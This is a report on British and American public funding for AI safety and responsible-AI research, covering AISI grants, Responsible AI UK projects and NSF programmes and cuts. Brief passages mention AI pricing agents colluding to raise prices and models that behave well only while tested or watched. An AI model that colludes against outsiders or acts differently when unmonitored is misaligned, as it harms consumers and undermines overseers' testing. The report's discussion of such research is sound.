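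Testing AI agents on games like this has two problems. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about these games, so an agent that behaves well may only be repeating the textbook answer, and researchers have to disguise the game to find out. Cooperation also isn't always good. If the four players are pricing agents for rival supermarkets, cooperating means raising prices together, and shoppers pay more. An evaluation therefore has to measure the effect on outsiders as well as how well the agents do as a group. A project that tests models could fit a systems call because four agents that each pass every safety test alone may still fix prices together, which a developer testing one model at a time would miss.

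### What had the projects produced by 2026?

AISI planned for the projects to start on 5 February 2025 and run for twelve months, so they should have finished in early 2026. It required grant holders to make their findings public and release any software under an open licence. In May 2026, AISI's *Grants* page still described all twenty projects as being in their delivery period. This is weak evidence of a delay, because parts of the page were evidently out of date. It still invited people to a webinar on 12 June 2025.

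Neither that page nor the award announcement lists a paper or a tool from Hawes and Chang, Macrae, Neff or Du. This is weak evidence about their productivity, since journal articles often appear a year or more after a grant ends and universities publish them without telling the funder's web team. But AISI had not given the public a way to see, on either page, what the first round achieved. This matters because the programme's stated aims included building a new field, and newcomers need to be able to find the work.

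### Did the new name change the scope?

Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government described the change partly as a new direction and partly as a continuation of existing work. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it said that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of the British approach to AI. It also announced a team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that national security would "continue to be a driving principle", and that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on. Sims, writing for a security industry magazine, quotes him as saying that the institute's work "will not change".

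Kyle was more specific in a letter he sent to the chair of a Commons select committee on the same day as his statement. He wrote that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (UK government, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, objected to the narrower approach. He told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority, and that it was unclear who would deal with those harms if AISI didn't.

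The change came too late to affect what people applied for, because applications had closed in November 2024. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) had planned to make its final decisions by mid-January. The copy of the scope document that AISI kept online after the renaming, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, has the same topics as the October 2024 version, including biased transport systems and AI that reinforces social biases in the emergency services. But this is weak evidence that AISI was still interested in those topics, since nobody could apply under the document any more.

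The awards are slightly better evidence. AISI announced them under its new name, and they include projects on wearable devices, local government and clinics, which have little to do with weapons or crime. If ministers had wanted the programme to match Kyle's letter, these would have been obvious projects to drop. But none of the twenty titles mentions bias or discrimination. That may be because reviewers preferred other proposals before anyone outside government knew about the renaming, and some projects, such as the one on the public sector, may well deal with bias anyway.

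AISI's in-house work on social systems grew after the renaming, although the government stopped presenting bias as part of the institute's job. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists "Societal Resilience" as a new research activity for 2025. It covers over-reliance on AI, instability when many agents interact, and threats to jobs, all subjects from the grant call. The team planned to use interviews, case studies and field observation alongside statistics.

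### What happened to the second phase?

The UK government set the fund at £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase. Twenty awards at the maximum of £200,000 would use up that £4 million exactly, leaving £4.5 million. UK government guidance in May 2024 said it would later invite bids for "more substantial proposals", and UKRI also promised larger grants when it recruited reviewers. One of AISI's main criteria for judging the first phase was whether the small grants identified promising directions for larger ones.

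In March 2025 AISI opened a separate scheme, the Challenge Fund. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced £5 million for grants of up to £200,000 and called it the first fund created under the AI Security Institute. The government didn't describe it as the second phase of the systemic safety grants, although the sum is close to the missing £4.5 million. Its awards are no larger than the seed grants. It accepts universities and non-profit organisations from any country but not companies, so Newton's Tree could not have led a bid. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists its priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, so one of the four concerns the wider setting.

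AISI also could not have used results from the first round to design the new fund, which opened only a month after the systemic projects were due to start. AISI had told applicants in October that it expected to draw on the first phase when deciding what to fund next.

By August 2025, the AI Security Institute was encouraging unsuccessful applicants to "Systemic Safety Phase 1" to apply to the Alignment Project, in its published answers to questions about that project. This would have suited a team with a proposal on agents, but a team that had followed the scope rule and designed a study of hospital wards would have had to turn it into a different project.

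One source reports a second phase. *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, an older news story updated by the algorithm-auditing company BABL AI, states that the department confirmed another £4 million to £4.5 million in July 2025, with a call in October and decisions by early 2026. There are reasons to doubt this account. It attributes a report from summer 2025 to the "AI Safety Institute", a name the institute had dropped months earlier, and AISI's grants page in May 2026 did not mention an October call. The page was out of date in places, so the omission is not conclusive, but a funder would normally add an open competition for millions of pounds promptly.

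AISI most likely spent the first £4 million as planned, then moved its grant-making to the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project without holding the larger systemic round it had promised. The department's published grant spending or a minister's answer to a parliamentary question could confirm this. If so, researchers who had spent a year gaining access to wards, courts or council offices had no follow-on programme designed for them. They could still apply to the Challenge Fund under societal resilience for the same £200,000, but would compete with applicants from anywhere in the world.

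## What did Responsible AI UK fund?

Responsible AI UK is the largest of the three British programmes and was created to bring disciplines together. It began in May 2023, before the government set up the AI Safety Institute. It has funded work on police facial recognition, medical chatbots, electoral spending and bias in AI-generated music. Its three large "keystone" projects received about £10.5 million between them.

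### Where did the money and the people come from?

UKRI committed £31 million to the programme through its Technology Missions Fund and its engineering and physical sciences council, EPSRC. It added £4 million in May 2024, according to the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances*, bringing the total to the £35 million that King's College London quotes. The Southampton announcement explains the use of £1.4 million of the extra money, which paid for two smaller projects.

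UKRI created the Technology Missions Fund to speed up the development and adoption of AI, engineering biology, telecommunications and quantum technologies. Responsible and trustworthy AI is one of four aims for its £110 million of AI spending, along with productivity, healthcare and lower greenhouse emissions. This programme's funding therefore linked safety research to adoption before Peter Kyle did so when he opened the systemic safety grants.

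The University of Southampton leads the programme, with partners at seven other universities. Many of its leaders had worked together on an earlier UKRI programme, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which studied robots, vehicles and other machines that act without constant human control. Gopal Ramchurn, the chief executive, directed that programme's central hub, and Joel Fischer and Kate Devlin also held senior posts there, according to RAi UK's first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024). Three other leaders, Gina Neff, Jack Stilgoe and Shoaib Ehsan, later won systemic safety grants.

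By late 2024 the programme had five main strands:

- Keystone projects (three) are large consortia that run for up to four years.
- Impact accelerators (seven) turn existing research into tools, guidance or training.
- International partnerships (eleven) link British teams with researchers abroad.
- Satellite projects (two) deal with productivity and public opinion, and UKRI paid for them with its extra money.
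- Skills projects (six) produce courses and teaching materials.

Postdoctoral researchers also lead a set of smaller "cornerstone" projects. The first four strands received more than 370 applications and funded 23 projects, or about one in sixteen, which is close to the success rate for the systemic safety grants.

### How did the keystone call bring disciplines together?

UKRI listed thirteen fields and refused bids that lacked a mix of technical and non-technical researchers. It also asked each consortium to bring in policymakers or advisory groups, businesses and civil society. It wanted teams that would "co-create research with industry and the public". It ruled out applicants who showed no interest in working beyond their own disciplines. UKRI argued that large, stable grants would give teams time to build these collaborations.

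The call opened on 30 November 2023, and expressions of interest were due on 15 December. Teams had about two weeks to find partners among lawyers, computer scientists, companies and charities, which was realistic mainly for people who already knew one another. The programme had held four town halls and 22 roundtables beforehand, so researchers who attended them had some warning.

UKRI also fixed the start and end dates, allowed no extensions and let annual spending differ from the plan by no more than 5%. Like the one-year limit on the systemic grants, these rules are harder on researchers who need permission to watch people at work than on those who test software.

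UKRI made three awards, the fewest it had planned, each close to the £3.5 million maximum.

### PROBabLE Futures: uncertainty in criminal justice

Marion Oswald, a professor of law at Northumbria University, leads PROBabLE Futures, which received nearly £3.5 million. The project studies what happens when one part of the criminal justice system acts on an uncertain AI output from another part.

Suppose police scan 50,000 faces outside a stadium to look for ten wanted people. The software spots nine of them, but it also wrongly flags about fifty other people, or one in every thousand. Only nine of the 59 alerts, about 15%, are correct. An officer who handles all the alerts soon learns to check them, but a jury told only that the system matched the defendant and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand may conclude that he is almost certainly guilty.

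The team covers law, ethics and computing. It studies how the police and courts use facial recognition, predictive tools, language models and network analysis, from the first investigation to probation. It also examines how well oversight works, including oversight by independent scrutiny panels. According to RAi UK (2025), the programme's second annual report, the team's products include a checklist for police forces and the first international collection of mock trial studies, which test how people in a simulated court respond to uncertain AI evidence.

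The annual report describes what the team has produced and whom it has advised, including the Ministry of Justice, the College of Policing and a parliamentary committee, but gives no results from the mock trials. It describes the project as providing the evidence needed to prevent miscarriages of justice, but that is still an aim. A useful test would be whether jurors reach better verdicts when they hear the probability instead of just "match".

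### PHAWM: audits by people who aren't AI specialists

Simone Stumpf, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, leads Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM). The project has 31 researchers from seven universities and 28 outside partners, including Microsoft, Nokia and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator. It studies whether people with no background in AI can audit an AI system that affects them, and builds software to help them.

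The team works on health, media content, cultural heritage, and content generation such as collaborative writing. It ran three-hour workshops with 17 patients, teachers and parents to find out what information they would need and how they would define and measure harm. Ninety-six people who work in cultural heritage took part in six workshops and two evaluation sessions. The team released the first version of its software, with open code, in October 2025.

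The clearest finding so far is that participants in both groups preferred the term "event" to "harm", because they wanted audits to include good outcomes as well as bad ones. That could make audits fairer, but if auditors add good and bad events together, small benefits to thousands of patients could hide a serious harm to a few.

The non-technical knowledge in this project comes largely from the participants. RAi UK says the team has published at three conferences, all of which are computing conferences. A comparison would show that the method works if patients and specialists audited the same system and the patients found faults that the specialists missed. The annual report doesn't include such a comparison.

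### AdSoLve: language models in medicine and law

Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, leads AdSoLve, which also received about £3.5 million. It studies the limitations of language models in medical diagnosis, mental health support and legal advice. Its team planned to work with clinicians, lawyers and other users to write a benchmark (a standard set of tests), and then to improve the models where they did badly. One planned improvement was better reasoning about time. A model needs this to identify from a patient's notes, for example, whether a symptom began before or after a change of medicine.

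Lawyers, ethicists and clinicians help to decide first what counts as a good answer, and then whether a technical fix has helped. Of the keystone projects, this one works most directly on the models.

AdSoLve has the most striking results in the annual report. RAi UK states that three NHS trusts piloted its toolkit, with a 15% reduction in identified demographic bias in diagnostic tools and a 20% increase in clinicians' confidence in the tools' output. The report doesn't explain how either figure was measured, how many tools or clinicians were involved, or what the comparison was.

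Both numbers are hard to interpret without those details. If a tool misses 10% of cancers in one group of patients and 6% in another, a 15% reduction would narrow the gap from 4 percentage points to 3.4. A reduction in "identified" bias could mean that the tools improved or that testers looked less thoroughly. Greater confidence in the tools is only good if they are reliable enough to justify it.

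### The smaller projects

Economics was not among the thirteen fields in the keystone call, but UKRI funded it separately. It gave the Productivity Institute, a research body, £650,000 for a satellite project on how incentives, business models and regulation could encourage responsible AI. The economist Diane Coyle led the work, which included competition policy, the regulation of industries such as water and rail, and a database of how AI is used across the economy.

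The other satellite project, Public Voices in AI, received £750,000. Its team reviewed more than 300 studies of public attitudes and surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. It also gave up to £195,000 to four projects led by or working with under-represented groups, such as platform workers and asylum seekers. This is close to what Lazar and Nelson argue for, since these groups could investigate AI themselves instead of only answering researchers' questions. But £195,000 is only about 0.6 per cent of £35 million.

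Some of the other teams worked on rules. Karen Yeung's team at the University of Birmingham helped draft the European technical standards for AI and secured provisions on fundamental rights, though these will matter only if the published versions keep them. Andrew McStay's project at Bangor University led to a standard on AI that claims to emulate human empathy, which the engineering body IEEE published in 2024. At Sheffield Hallam University, Babak Akhgar's team consulted the public and police specialists to write twelve accountability principles for police AI. Five police forces were reviewing the guidance when the 2025 report came out.

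The 2026 awards are much smaller. In January, RAi UK (2026) announced close to £200,000 for eleven collaboration grants, or about £18,000 each. They cover AI skills, engineering, sustainability, and the costs and benefits of deployment. One team is evaluating software that listens to consultations and writes the notes, in two NHS trusts, and another is studying whether AI could widen the gender pay gap. A grant of this size can pay for a few months of one researcher's time or a series of meetings, but not for the kind of collaboration that the keystone call was designed to build.

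RAi UK's newsletter *RAi CONNECT* (2026) describes a later call for computing time, which offered £200,000 in credits for Amazon's cloud services in awards of £2,500 or £5,000. That would make 40 to 80 awards. Only researchers already connected with the programme could apply in the first round, which closed on 17 July 2026, but later rounds are due to open to academics elsewhere. The credits would let a small team test or adapt an existing model, but not train a large one.

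### Which results did anyone measure?

The 2025 annual report mixes counts, estimates and hopes. Its main source of figures is Researchfish, an online system where British grant holders record the results of their grants. The table shows the basis for some of the main claims.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least £3 million in follow-on funding | The programme's own estimate |
| £1.9 million in future funding | Entries in Researchfish, August 2025 |
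| 157 publications and 36 influences on policy | Entries in Researchfish, August 2025 |
| More than 56,000 views of free courses on AI and law | Count of course views |
| 15% less identified bias and 20% more clinician confidence (AdSoLve) | Figures given without a method |
| AI tools that prevent miscarriages of justice (PROBabLE Futures) | An aim, with no outcome measured |

The estimate of follow-on funding is £1.1 million higher than the recorded figure. RAi UK doesn't explain the difference, but some grants may have arrived after August, and some researchers may not have recorded theirs. The recorded figure is safer to quote.

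The recorded figures come from the grant recipients and count activity rather than its effects. An "influence on policy" can be a change in official guidance or a researcher giving evidence to a committee that then ignores it. The 56,000 course views show that people were interested, but not whether any lawyer now spots an invented case before it reaches a judge.

RAi UK counted 236 companies among the organisations it had engaged (57% of the total), compared with 37 non-governmental organisations (9%) and 35 government agencies. The programme has clearly brought in industry, as the keystone call asked, but it has far fewer links with organised civil society.

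### Has anyone evaluated it independently?

There appears to be no independent evaluation of Responsible AI UK. One would be useful, partly because the programme's leaders also take part in projects it funds, though such overlaps are common in a small field. Fischer and Devlin are on the team for a partnership with the University of Texas, and Stilgoe was part of Public Voices in AI.

Two wider evaluations may cover Responsible AI UK. In January 2025 UKRI (2025) published a £499,060 contract for the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate EPSRC's investments in AI between 2013 and 2029. The notice doesn't mention Responsible AI UK, but the dates and the funder fit. The final phase is due for publication in 2029/30. UKRI has also commissioned an evaluation of the whole Technology Missions Fund, according to Intelapp's *PS23300*, a copy of an award notice on a procurement website. That fund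 is worth £320 million, so the evaluation may include very little about one programme within it.

The earlier Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme gives some idea of what to expect from Responsible AI UK. In *Final Evaluation of the UKRI Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)*, Rosemberg, Brown and Yordanova (2026) assessed the £831 million fund that paid for this programme and 33 others. For example, they found that information from the programme's hub helped inform the Department for Transport's 2025 action plan on AI. Across the whole fund, they found research being used in policy and practice but no empirical evidence yet of wider social outcomes. They did not regard this as failure, because some outcomes may take two or three years to appear after a programme ends.

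The keystone projects can run until spring 2028, so their effects will show around 2030 or 2031 if they take as long. Frontier Economics would then be writing its final report too early to see most of those effects, and UKRI would have had to decide what to fund next without it.

### How much of it is alignment research?

Very little of the portfolio is alignment research in the strict sense, because the keystone call had a broader scope. In the call, UKRI wrote that the government had recently highlighted longer-term AI safety issues but that "short to medium term risks remain outstanding". It defined AI safety as making sure that a system works as intended in ethical, legal, policy and technical terms. This definition covers both a hospital chatbot that gives biased advice and one that deceives its users.

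The closest project is probably DOMINOS, an impact accelerator that Radu Calinescu leads at the University of York. It deals with rules that an autonomous system should follow for social, legal or ethical reasons. For example, a care robot might have to call for help if a resident falls, and never contact anyone without the resident's consent. Each rule is sensible, but they conflict when a resident falls and refuses help. The DOMINOS team writes such rules in a formal language so that software can search for conflicts before anyone builds the robot. Checking every situation by hand would be impractical, since twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million combinations.

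This helps with half of the alignment problem, which is stating what people intend without contradiction. The other half is making a trained model act on those intentions, including when nobody is checking. Proving that a set of rules is consistent doesn't show that a language model will follow them.

AdSoLve also overlaps with alignment, because its team tests and changes the behaviour of language models, but it mostly deals with whether models are accurate, fair and useful in medicine and law. The phrase "situational awareness" seems to mean different things in the two fields. AdSoLve's team wanted to give models more of it, which in a clinic or a law firm presumably means a better grasp of the patient's or client's circumstances. Alignment researchers usually mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, and they worry that a model that knows it is being tested could behave well only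 during the test.

Two smaller pieces of work are relevant. Jayati Deshmukh, Ramchurn and colleagues built a game that draws out people's ethical preferences, which bears on how an AI system could learn what they want. Lars Kunze has an enterprise fellowship, a grant for turning research into a business, to develop software that would explain accidents and predict new ones using data from "black box" recorders in autonomous machines. Kunze's project is closer to AI control than to alignment, and the software would be most useful where the machine has no reason to hide what it is doing.

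None of the case studies in the 2025 annual report mentions deception, or models that behave differently when there is no sign of monitoring. Responsible AI UK has since taken more interest in the most advanced models, but as a commentator. Its September 2026 newsletter promoted a blog post about Anthropic's decision not to submit a model, Mythos 5.1, to the AI Security Institute for testing.

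## What did the US National Science Foundation fund, and what survived 2025?

NSF kept responsible technology and technical AI safety in separate programmes. Its broadest programme on AI and society was ReDDDoT, which made its first awards in 2024. In April 2025 NSF began ending grants that didn't fit its new priorities, and a year later it announced it would close its social science directorate.

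### ReDDDoT and its mandate from Congress

Section 10387 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 lists ten key technologies, with AI first, and five national challenges, such as workforce skills and unequal access to education. Congress asked NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships to build partnerships around these technologies and to find ways of reducing risks to society early. NSF cited that section and Section 10398 as the basis for ReDDDoT, and limited the main 2024 grants to AI, biotechnology, and preventing or mitigating disasters.

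Five philanthropic funders joined NSF: Siegel Family Endowment, Pivotal Ventures, the Ford Foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. They promised annual contributions but took no part in the review. NSF could show them proposals and unsigned reviews. The funders could not choose which projects received money, although they had presumably agreed to the programme's aims before they paid.

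NSF normally sends a proposal to between three and ten outside reviewers, whom a programme officer picks for their knowledge of its fields. Reviewers judge every proposal on intellectual merit and broader impacts (the benefit to society). ReDDDoT also required them to consider whether the project met a real need, whether the team would share its results across disciplines and sectors, and whether the team's composition and expertise suited its goals. The last criterion depended on each project's goals, so two cryptographers could have met it with a good plan for involving the people their work affected. Teams applying for the largest grants also had to submit a plan of one to three pages for organising and sustaining their collaboration.

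The first round funded preparation in Phase 1 and full projects by experienced teams in Phase 2. The table compares NSF's plans with its list of awards.

| Type of grant | Maximum size | Planned | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 planning grants | $300,000 over two years | 10 to 12 | 21 |
| Phase 1 research networks | $500,000 over three to four years | 2 | None listed |
| Phase 1 workshops | $75,000 over one year | 8 to 10 | 9 |
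| Phase 2 projects | $1.5 million over three years | 8 to 12 | 14 |

The programme funded 37 projects, though NSF announced 44 teams because it listed each university in a joint project separately. The 14 Phase 2 awards cover eight projects, and two of the planning grants are for the same project. NSF's reported spending supports this count. Eight Phase 2 projects, 20 planning projects and nine workshops, all at their maximum size, would cost just under $18.7 million, and NSF said it had spent more than $18 million.

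Twenty of the 37 projects have AI in their titles. The others include work on flooding, phosphorus pollution and human waste. None of the titles mentions alignment, deception or human control of AI. The project that comes closest to addressing a catastrophic risk is a Texas A&M University workshop on AI and biosecurity.

### Three of the AI awards

Researchers at Georgetown, Columbia and Maryland universities and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center are studying how public-interest organisations can train AI on personal data without exposing anyone's information. The project combines ethnography, in which researchers observe how an organisation makes decisions, with a mathematical technique called differential privacy.

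A procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record barely changes what it is likely to produce. More exactly, the probability of any set of outputs can change by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε at 0.1 the probability can rise by about 11%, and with ε at 1 it can nearly triple.

Suppose a tenants' charity wants to publish how many of its clients face eviction. A standard method is to add random noise whose average size is 1/ε. If the true figure is 40, the published figure will be off by about 1 on average when ε is 1, and by about 10 when ε is 0.1. An error of 10 could hide a local crisis but would hardly matter in a national total. Similarly, training a model with stronger privacy usually makes it less accurate.

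The charity can't determine the right ε mathematically. The choice depends on what the clients fear, what the staff need the figure for, and who has the authority to decide. According to NSF's description of the award, the team will use ethnography to find where organisations face these choices, then test ways of involving the people affected and build software that shows the trade-offs. The project is a good example of work that needs both disciplines.

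In the second project, Indiana University and the Mozilla Foundation are building datasets for language software, which they proposed to recruit communities to create. The university's linguistics department announced the grant in *Dr. Francis Tyers has received a grant from NSF agency* (2024). Mozilla already runs Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech. The work needs linguists, engineers and community organisers. Its likely benefit is software that works for more people, which is a responsible-AI goal but has little to do with whether a model follows its users' intentions.

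The third is a planning grant to the University of California, Santa Cruz, for work on speech AI with grassroots groups of people who stutter. Speech software often handles stuttering badly, and the usual measure of its accuracy is part of the problem. Researchers count the words that the software substitutes, leaves out or inserts, then divide by the number of words in a reference transcript. Suppose a caller says "I want a refill" but repeats "want" twice, and the software writes down every repetition. The error rate is 50% if the reference is the four-word sentence, because the software has inserted two words, but zero if the reference is a verbatim transcript. Some speakers may want software to remove the repetitions, while others may regard that as correcting how they talk, so engineers have to ask them before deciding what an accurate transcript is.

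### Technical safety and fairness had their own programmes

In its ReDDDoT call, NSF suggested other programmes that might suit applicants better, including Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it opened in 2023 with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The three funders planned to spend $20 million on technical research into the safety of systems that contain trained models. Applicants had to aim for strong evidence, from mathematical proof or systematic testing, that a system would stay safe in conditions not covered in its training. NSF also wanted ways to monitor systems for unexpected behaviour and to inspect a model's internal workings for faults that outside tests miss.

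Most of this is close to alignment research, and the work on internal inspection could help detect a model that behaves well only when someone is checking. The sum was similar to ReDDDoT's, but all of it was for AI safety, while ReDDDoT also funded biotechnology and disaster projects. NSF chooses reviewers for their knowledge of a proposal's fields, so a technical call would mostly have drawn technical reviewers, and sociologists were much more likely to review ReDDDoT proposals.

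NSF's earlier programme on Fairness in AI, a partnership with Amazon, began in 2019. Each partner planned to contribute about $10 million over three years. Amazon, like the foundations behind ReDDDoT, had no role in selecting the projects. The programme covered biased decisions, explanations and accountability, and NSF welcomed social scientists as well as computer scientists.

The mathematics of fairness shows why a computer scientist might want their help. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which loan applicants will default, and assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group 200 would default, and in the second 500 would. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the future defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. By those two measures it treats the groups equally. But in the first group it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 people who would have repaid,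 or 5%, and in the second it wrongly flags 100 of 500, or 20%.

Retraining cannot equalise all three figures while the default rates differ, unless the predictions are perfect. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most for loans and ask why the default rates differ. Economists, lawyers and philosophers can contribute more to those questions than to training the model.

Having three programmes let NSF fund different kinds of work without making them compete under one definition of safety. But the split also forced a team working on both a model's behaviour and its use in hospitals to choose which to emphasise.

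### A second call in the month of the cuts

NSF published a second ReDDDoT call in April 2025. HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*, an entry in a commercial grants database, lists a total of $12 million for about 31 awards and dates the call to 18 April. The University of Utah's *NSF Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)*, a notice to its researchers, gives 3 April as the opening date. Both list a deadline of 8 July.

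NSF kept the three subjects and the aim of building ethical, legal and societal considerations into technology. It renamed the grant types Execute, Explore and Inform. In 2025 it also replaced a 2024 goal of empowering communities, "including economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations", with one of empowering "all Americans", and dropped the word "inclusive" from its goal of creating broad communities of interest.

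The new wording matched a statement of priorities that NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued on 18 April. In it, NSF (2025) required efforts to widen participation in science to be open to all Americans, and ruled out projects that benefited only subgroups defined by protected characteristics such as race or sex. NSF began terminating grants that didn't fit these priorities.

NSF appears not to have announced any awards from the second call. The directorate that ran the programme did not mention ReDDDoT in its review of 2025, which highlighted new money for wireless networks, biotechnology, privacy-enhancing technologies and critical minerals (NSF, 2025). This is only moderate evidence that the competition produced no awards. The review was a letter of highlights, and it went out before January 2026, NSF's six-month target for deciding on this call's proposals. NSF can also make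 awards without a press release. But the first round took only about five months from deadline to awards, so by late 2026 a second set of winners should have been easy to find.

This left the holders of the 2024 planning grants in a difficult position. NSF had paid them to form teams and prepare for a Phase 2 competition under "a future ReDDDoT program solicitation", and most had up to two years, until about autumn 2026. The second call closed less than a year after they started. In February 2026, NSF's chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, said the agency would cut its funding calls from more than 200 to 100 or fewer, as Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026) reported. Brian Stone, the acting director, said the remaining calls would be broader. A planning team might fit one of those, but it would have to compete with applicants who had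 never needed to include lawyers or community groups in their projects.

### Which grants ended?

The first terminations removed more than 406 grants, roughly 90 of them from the Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (SBE), according to *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025). FABBS, the federation of psychology and neuroscience societies that published it, also reported that NSF had sent proposals awaiting final approval back to its programme officers for a second look and dissolved most of its advisory committees.

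The cuts soon grew to more than 1,660 terminated grants worth over $1 billion, according to the American Educational Research Association (AERA). Almost half came from NSF's education directorate and just under a fifth from its social, behavioral and economic sciences directorate (SBE). AERA was suing NSF at the time, but its total is close to other plaintiffs' figures.

NSF said that grants on diversity, equity and inclusion, on environmental justice, and on misinformation no longer fitted its priorities. It did not name AI, which remained one of the administration's priorities. But many projects on AI and society study who is harmed by a system or how people come to believe false content, which are close to the subjects NSF named. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder, who studies the ethics of technology, reportedly lost a grant on AI literacy. NSF publishes a list of terminated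 awards but doesn't sort it by this kind of subject, so there is no official count of the AI-and-society grants on it.

The rule on misinformation had the broadest effect on AI safety. NSF said it would not support research that aimed to combat misinformation and could be used to infringe constitutionally protected speech. Researchers could still argue that their work didn't have that effect, but few would spend months on a proposal that depended on winning the argument. In Britain, AISI's systemic grants had paid for research on disinformation during security incidents, but an American team with the same idea would have had to look for money outside NSF.

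Judging by their titles, some ReDDDoT projects were more exposed to termination than others. A Phase 2 project on the integrity of digital content, shared by three universities, sounds close to misinformation, and a planning grant at Michigan State University concerned "culturally centered" AI literacy. The Santa Cruz project on stuttering was probably safer, because NSF said it could still support technology for people with disabilities even if a study recruited only disabled people. Titles don't show which grants NSF ended, but the privacy project did survive. NSF lists Georgetown's $826,361 share as active until September 2027.

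NSF also funded new work of this kind. A New York University project led by the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich received $399,999 to train engineers and computer scientists to treat responsibility as part of their job, according to NSF's award record. The project started in September 2025, five months after the terminations began. Such a project is easier to present as improving the technical workforce than a study of who loses out when employers use AI.

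The same preference is visible in school research. Klein (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Slashes STEM Education Research Grants* that NSF had closed four programmes on teaching science, technology, engineering and mathematics and opened a $30 million call focused mainly on AI. Experts estimated the overall cut to such research at about half. The maximum grant fell from $5 million to $750,000. Bill Penuel, an education researcher at Colorado, said this would end large studies that follow many schools, observe lessons and measure what pupils learn. Under those limits, a researcher could study how a few classes use a chatbot but would struggle to show whether it helps or harms pupils in general.

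NSF told grant holders that it would not consider appeals, reasoning that it hadn't accused them of wrongdoing and so there was nothing to dispute. It also waived the final reports that recipients normally write, including the summary for the public. That saved researchers some work, but it probably means that nobody will write down the findings of many half-finished studies.

### What did the courts restore?

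Researchers and states challenged the terminations in several courts, with mixed results. The clearest success came from a case brought on behalf of University of California researchers. On 23 June 2025 a federal court in northern California ordered NSF to reinstate grants that it had ended by form letter and that named one of the university's researchers as a leader. As of July 2025, NSF said it was reinstating 114 awards at 45 institutions. The researchers got back their remaining money and original end dates, but had to request an extension to make up the lost weeks.

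The order was preliminary, so it protected researchers only while the case continued. Its protection also depended on where they worked. If NSF had ended the Santa Cruz grant on stuttering with a form letter, the order would have restored it. Fiesler, at Colorado, was not covered unless a University of California researcher co-led her project.

A group of states with Democratic attorneys general sued in a New York court in May over what they said was more than $1.4 billion in lost funding. The court denied a preliminary injunction on 1 August, and the states dropped the case on 25 August, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *NSF Funding* (2025).

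In June, several educational and labour organisations, including AERA, sued NSF in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation* summarises their argument that NSF broke administrative law and the constitution by ending grants en masse with a stock phrase about priorities. The court declined to stop the terminations while it heard the case. *Ongoing Case Challenges Mass Cancellation of 1,600+ Crucial Science Grants*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Democracy Forward, described the case as continuing. By the end of July 2025, the known rulings had together restored about 7% of AERA's total of terminated grants.

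### The closure of the social science directorate

In May 2025 NSF planned to abolish the divisions within all eight of its directorates, according to Eos' *NSF Plans to Abolish Divisions*. This could change who judges future grants, because division directors usually give final approval to awards. The agency lost 18.3% of its staff between September 2024 and October 2025, and in February 2026 Cheatham said that its workforce of about 1,300 was too small.

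NSF also gave programme officers more discretion over how many outside reviews a proposal needs, to speed up awards. That could be sensible for a proposal in a single field, but one like the privacy project needs at least one reviewer who understands the mathematics and another who can judge the ethnography. An officer in a hurry may get only the mathematical review.

SBE has suffered most. ReDDDoT had relied on it directly, since two of the eight programme officers NSF listed for the 2024 call came from SBE. The directorate gives out about $247 million a year, nearly two-thirds of all federal grants for research in the social, behavioural and economic sciences. The White House had proposed cutting what it called "woke social, behavioral and economic sciences" (quoted in E&E News' *Democratic states sue Trump administration over NSF cuts*). Congress declined, and in the report accompanying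 NSF's budget in January 2026 it told the agency not to cut SBE's funding by more than 5%.

On 3 April 2026 NSF's leaders announced that they would close the directorate anyway during the 2027 financial year. This account comes from a later lawsuit against the closure, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *Scientists Sue as Trump Administration Tries to Deliver 'Crushing Blow'*. Common Dreams is a campaigning outlet and the complaint is one side's case, but other reports support the main point that the money had nearly stopped. *The potential consequences of cutting funds for behavioral science* (Riddle, 2026) cites a count by the advocacy group Grant Witness of seven SBE grants awarded by 28 May, compared with hundreds in a usual year. In August, NSF announced $1.5 billion in new funding opportunities with none for SBE, according to *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral,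 cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026).

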